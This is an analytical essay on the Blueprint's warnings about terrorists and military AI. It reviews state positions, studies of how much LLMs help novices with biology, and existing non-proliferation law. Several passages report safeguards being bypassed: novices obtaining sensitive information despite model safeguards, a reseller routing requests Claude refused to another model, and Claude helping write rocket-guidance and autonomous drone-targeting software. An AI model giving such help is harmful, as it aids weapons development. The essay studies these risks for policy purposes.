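This objection has limited force, because the Blueprint creates no export controls and the United States was restricting chip sales to China before it existed. A state that declines to endorse the Blueprint gains no protection from such restrictions, but it avoids lending political support to a sentence that a supplier might later quote to justify them. That concern is real but modest, and the drafters could have met most of it by naming terrorist groups in paragraph 6, as they did in paragraph 5, and extending the proviso to lawful dual-use trade between states.

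### The United States changes position

The United States endorsed the Call to Action and the Blueprint and supported the 2024 UN resolution. Under the Trump administration, it voted against the successor resolution in committee on 6 November 2025, and Russia also opposed it (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly then adopted the text by 167 votes to 5.

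Three months later, the United States and China both opted out of the Pathways. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) quotes no American official on the reason. Several delegates told Waldersee that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements.

The US administration's explanation of its November vote, which Just Security quotes, comes closest to an official reason. The administration said that the resolution risked creating "a global governance regime" with "centralized control" over AI and over American forces. It also argued that settling the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. In January 2026 the Department of War released an AI strategy that calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and allows "any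 lawful use" of AI.

This reasoning is somewhat convincing as an objection to the UN track. The 2025 resolution set up only a three-day exchange of views, but Just Security expected that meeting to prepare for an open-ended working group, and some states want a treaty. The reasoning is much less convincing as an objection to the Pathways, a voluntary document that leaves each government in charge of its own forces. But Yasmin Afina, who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies even though the text was non-binding.

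The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem to Waldersee as a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not. This explains why governments are reluctant to accept rules on testing or human control, which might slow an army down. The dilemma hardly applies to terrorists, because a government gives up no advantage over its rivals by keeping targeting software away from a terrorist group, unless it arms such groups itself.

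The United States has given no sign of disagreeing with the warning in paragraph 5. It accepted the wording in 2024, and the document it declined in 2026 did not contain that wording. In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), written for delivery ten days before the November vote, the United States predicted that AI would "increase confidence in arms control agreements", which is similar to a hope expressed in paragraph 5.

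### Objections to the wording on terrorists

None of the replies that China, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Pakistan and Russia sent to the UN in 2025 rejects the call to keep AI from terrorists. Iran came closest to objecting, over wording. It called "responsible application" too abstract and subjective, warned that it would "open the door to a politicized approach", and proposed "peaceful application" instead. Iran was writing about UN texts, but its argument would also apply to "irresponsible actors" in paragraph 6 of the Blueprint. As a government under sanctions, Iran has an interest in who applies that label. It would have less reason to worry about "terrorist groups" in paragraph 5, although states disagree about which groups are terrorist.

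Egypt, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia all warned that non-state actors might acquire AI or AI weapons, which is the concern of paragraph 6. None of them discussed whether AI could help a terrorist group make WMD. The General Assembly had asked only about AI in the military domain, so their silence on that point is unsurprising and is not evidence that they agree with paragraph 5.

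## Whether the warning is justified and whether the text adds anything

Hardly any government disputes the Blueprint's warning about terrorists, but governments can agree on a danger without much evidence for it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated the warning in his 2025 report on military AI, writing that AI can make chemical and biological weapons easier for governments and non-state actors to develop or obtain. He did not cite a study or estimate how much easier. He also left out nuclear weapons, which makes sense because a chatbot can do little to help a group get the enriched uranium or plutonium it would first need.

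### How much AI helps with biology

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the ability a person gains from using an AI system. In biology, the uplift on written problems is large. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, with novices who had only the internet. They worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate. On three of the four sets with expert scores, they beat experts who had used only the internet. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

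Results in a real laboratory were much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other half had only the internet. Everyone worked without a teacher on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

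So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect from LLMs. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with LLMs also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis of the pooled data estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a slight hindrance, no effect and more than a doubling. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on novices in mid-2025, but it doesn't settle much beyond that.

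In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for the reason in the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. Their analysis, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, concentrated on a task that began with planning at a computer. The original trial had counted 56 people in the LLM group as choosing the right materials, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had gone on to use a workable plan, because the models often gave wrong advice. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate in the lab work was as high as 41 per cent among those with a workable plan, compared with about 21 per cent implied by the earlier count.

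The 29 may have been the more able participants, in which case 41 per cent is too high for the group as a whole. Even so, the failure was due more to bad advice, and less to a lack of hands-on skill, than it first seemed. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. A repeat of the trial with current models could well show more uplift.

### The case for doubt

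MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists think current safeguards are sufficient. There are good reasons to doubt that better advice would be enough for a terrorist group. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and tested the steps separately. A terrorist group would have to find the materials, set up the laboratory and join the steps together, all in secret. It would still not have a weapon, because growing a pathogen is only part of the work.

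The case of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, offers some support for this view. The sect had trained scientists, a great deal of money and years to prepare. It killed more than a dozen people with sarin, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. However, some of those failures came from technical mistakes that a competent adviser might have caught.

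In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pick up by practice and cannot easily learn from a text. The paper concludes that security planners should not rely on inexperience to stop someone taking that route, although many people find the difficulty of laboratory work reassuring. This weakens the argument that attackers would lack the necessary skill, but does little to address the problems of materials and organisation.

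The trial also studied novices, whereas a group might recruit a trained biologist. The most relevant evidence on that question comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic writes that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models and has put stronger restrictions on them. This means Anthropic cannot rule out that the models would help such a user, but it is not a finding that they do.

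Anthropic also describes five cases in which people used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. The users were working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. None of the cases involves a terrorist group, so they fit better with the other half of paragraph 5, which is about proliferation by states.

There is less evidence on chemical weapons. MIT Technology Review reports that a drug-discovery system, set to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, generated 40,000 in six hours. The speed is alarming, but terrorist groups already have many known poisons to choose from. They have difficulty making, handling and delivering one, and a list of new candidates does not help with that.

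On this evidence, the first part of paragraph 5 is reasonable as a precaution, especially for biology, where models are improving and the possible harm is very large. Terrorists are not yet known to have used AI in the way that part describes.

### Armed groups and military AI

Militants often use drones, but not every drone attack supports paragraph 6, because a person can fly a drone and drop a bomb by remote control without AI. Solano (2026), in *Drone Terror Rising*, reports that armed drones played a key role when Islamic State West Africa Province attacked Nigerian forces in four places at once in late October 2025. Such attacks show that armed groups adopt cheap technology quickly, which is a reason to expect them to try AI as well. It is much harder to find a documented attack in which an armed group's drone used AI to choose or follow its target.

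A case in Yemen comes closer. Anthropic found that a cell in the north of the country had used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. The cell was also working on two missile programmes, one with a stated target range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) places the users in territory controlled by the Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran, which makes a link to the movement likely but does not establish one.

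Claude's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and the test apparently failed, since the users asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the cell had built simulation tools that it could run without Claude.

In Anthropic's other relevant case, a small team of apparent freelancers in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. They designed it to select targets, including people, and to order detonation without a human decision. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that anyone used it in an attack. Anthropic judged that the team was not a Russian state body but could not verify the team's claim to have state funding, so "non-state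 actor" may not be the right description.

These are the company's own accounts of its customers, and they cover only what it detected. They are still more informative than general warnings, partly because they show how poorly the Blueprint's two paragraphs fit real cases. The Yemeni cell used a civilian model to work on conventional missiles. Paragraph 5 does not apply because it is about WMD, and paragraph 6 hardly applies because ordinary guidance software written with the help of AI is not itself a military AI system. Paragraph 6 does fit the Russian team, which tried to obtain military AI. But the team built its system with a commercial coding tool, so armies could not have prevented this by guarding their own software.

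### What binding law already requires

Terrorists were trying to get chemical and biological weapons long before chatbots existed, and international law against this is fairly thorough. Resolution 1540 binds every UN member because the Security Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council impose obligations in response to threats to peace. States must outlaw efforts by non-state actors to acquire WMD, including attempts, assistance and financing. They must also secure sensitive materials, police their borders and control exports. A Security Council committee monitors implementation.

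The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to help "anyone", in any way, to do what the treaty prohibits. Each member must also ban people and companies in its territory from doing the same things, with criminal penalties. An international organisation carries out inspections.

The Biological Weapons Convention is older and has more gaps. It forbids transfers of biological weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", which includes terrorists. Its separate ban on assistance mentions only states, groups of states and international organisations. But each member must "prohibit and prevent" the development of such weapons anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, a duty that covers private groups. The convention has no inspectors to check compliance.

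Compared with these duties, paragraph 5 is weak. If the police arrest someone who used a chatbot to plan a nerve-agent attack, they can rely on laws that Resolution 1540 already required. Those laws apply whether or not the planner used AI.

The company that made the chatbot is a harder case, because criminal laws on assistance usually apply to people who knew what they were helping with, and the company probably did not know. Resolution 1540 also requires controls on "related materials", a term that includes technology, but only technology covered by a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list. A general-purpose chatbot would normally fall outside that definition unless a government chose to list it. Paragraph 5 is meant to stop AI from being used for proliferation regardless of what its maker intended, so it does cover the company's product. The duty to "prevent" in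 the Biological Weapons Convention might also cover it, if read generously.

Paragraph 5 therefore adds a little to the existing rules. It names AI as something governments should deal with, whereas the older texts leave each government to work that out. Guterres took a similar approach in 2025, when he asked states to meet their existing obligations in full and to evaluate systematically how AI affects the treaties.

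### The gap that paragraph 6 addresses

There is much less law on military AI itself. Ukraine said that no multilateral framework controls the spread of AI-enabled weapons. That is true of rules written for AI, but some general rules apply. Resolution 1373, which the Security Council adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, obliges states to eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists, and that includes armed drones whether or not they contain AI. The Arms Trade Treaty regulates exports of several kinds of conventional weapon, whatever software they run.

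Those rules work best for objects that are physically shipped. They work badly for a targeting program or a trained model file, which a thief can copy without depriving the owner of it. Resolution 1540 applies only when WMD or their means of delivery are involved. Paragraph 6 therefore points to a real gap, whereas most of the conduct that paragraph 5 warns about is already illegal.

This makes paragraph 6 the more useful of the two as a statement of a problem, but unfortunately it is also the vaguer. A binding rule would have to define "irresponsible actors", specify which capabilities are harmful, and set a procedure for deciding who may receive them. States would probably argue over each of these for years, since they are already so divided over export controls.

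### Shared norms and missing means

Manoj Harjani argues that the Blueprint has no guidance on implementation and no institution behind it. This criticism applies especially to paragraphs 5 and 6, which do not say who should act. In his commentary for RSIS, he suggests that the summit's five co-hosts could each lead a working group on one subject. He also suggests that endorsers could fund a wider mandate for the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, the expert body that the Dutch government set up, and that the regional consultations held before Seoul could become permanent.

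A working group could help with paragraph 6. Armed forces could compare how they protect models from theft and how they check the recipients of exported software, without first agreeing on a treaty. Paragraph 5 would be harder, because the people with the relevant knowledge are biosecurity specialists and AI companies' safety staff, who don't work under defence ministries.

Harjani also gave the main reply to his own criticism when he argued that the Blueprint signals agreement and can help norms take hold. As evidence that opinion is converging, he noted that the leaders of the United States and China agreed in Lima in 2024 that humans and not AI should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They signed no formal agreement, but he thought their public statement still carried weight.

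The example works well for nuclear decisions, because those two leaders control the conduct in question, but it is less helpful for terrorism. No respectable government defends giving WMD to terrorists, so the norm against it was already about as strong as a norm can be before the Seoul summit. When Harjani chose the three parts of the Blueprint with the most potential for norm-building, he picked human control over nuclear use, legal reviews of weapons and the governance of data, not the warning about terrorists.

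A norm could still be useful in a narrower way. If a government endorsed paragraph 5 and then let its companies release powerful models without testing them for biological risks, other endorsers could ask what it was doing to prevent misuse. That would turn a general wish into an expectation of reasonable care. But governments would have to be willing to ask, and the 2026 Pathways to Action does not repeat the wording. For paragraphs 5 and 6, Harjani's criticism is more convincing than his reply.

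### Whether a military declaration can reach civilian models

Private companies build and control most of the models relevant to paragraph 5. A foreign or defence ministry can endorse a sentence about them, but in most countries it does not regulate them. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes a clear separation at the UN, too, between the governance of military AI and that of civilian AI, and the UN's new scientific panel on AI may consider only non-military uses. But Guterres warned that civilian AI was moving into military use and asked states to examine how the line between the two was blurring.

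EU law applies to the companies much more directly. Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have duties concerning "systemic risk", which includes the risk that a model makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop. A voluntary Code of Practice, released in 2025 to help companies comply, directs these developers to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks by default. Bruun and colleagues report that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the code by January 2026. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, the relevant one here. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese company had signed.

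Those absences matter because users can switch to another company's model. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a reseller gave scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. When Claude refused a sensitive request, the reseller's system passed it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. One company's safeguards are useful, but they work much better if its competitors have similar ones.

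This is probably the best argument for an international text like paragraph 5, since no single government can set standards for every developer. But the Blueprint's list of endorsers is least helpful here, because China, which has some of the leading developers of models that anyone can download and run, did not endorse it.

National laws, export rules or military orders that cite the Blueprint are hard to find. The AI Act cannot be an example, because the EU adopted it before the Seoul summit. *EU recaps its action against the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction* (2026), a summary by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes WMD in the hands of non-state actors as an "existential terrorist threat" and says AI presents new challenges for non-proliferation. It also reports that the EU added member states' new controls on sensitive emerging technologies to its export rules in 2025.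 These steps are close to what paragraph 5 calls for, but the EU presents them as part of its own 2003 strategy against WMD.
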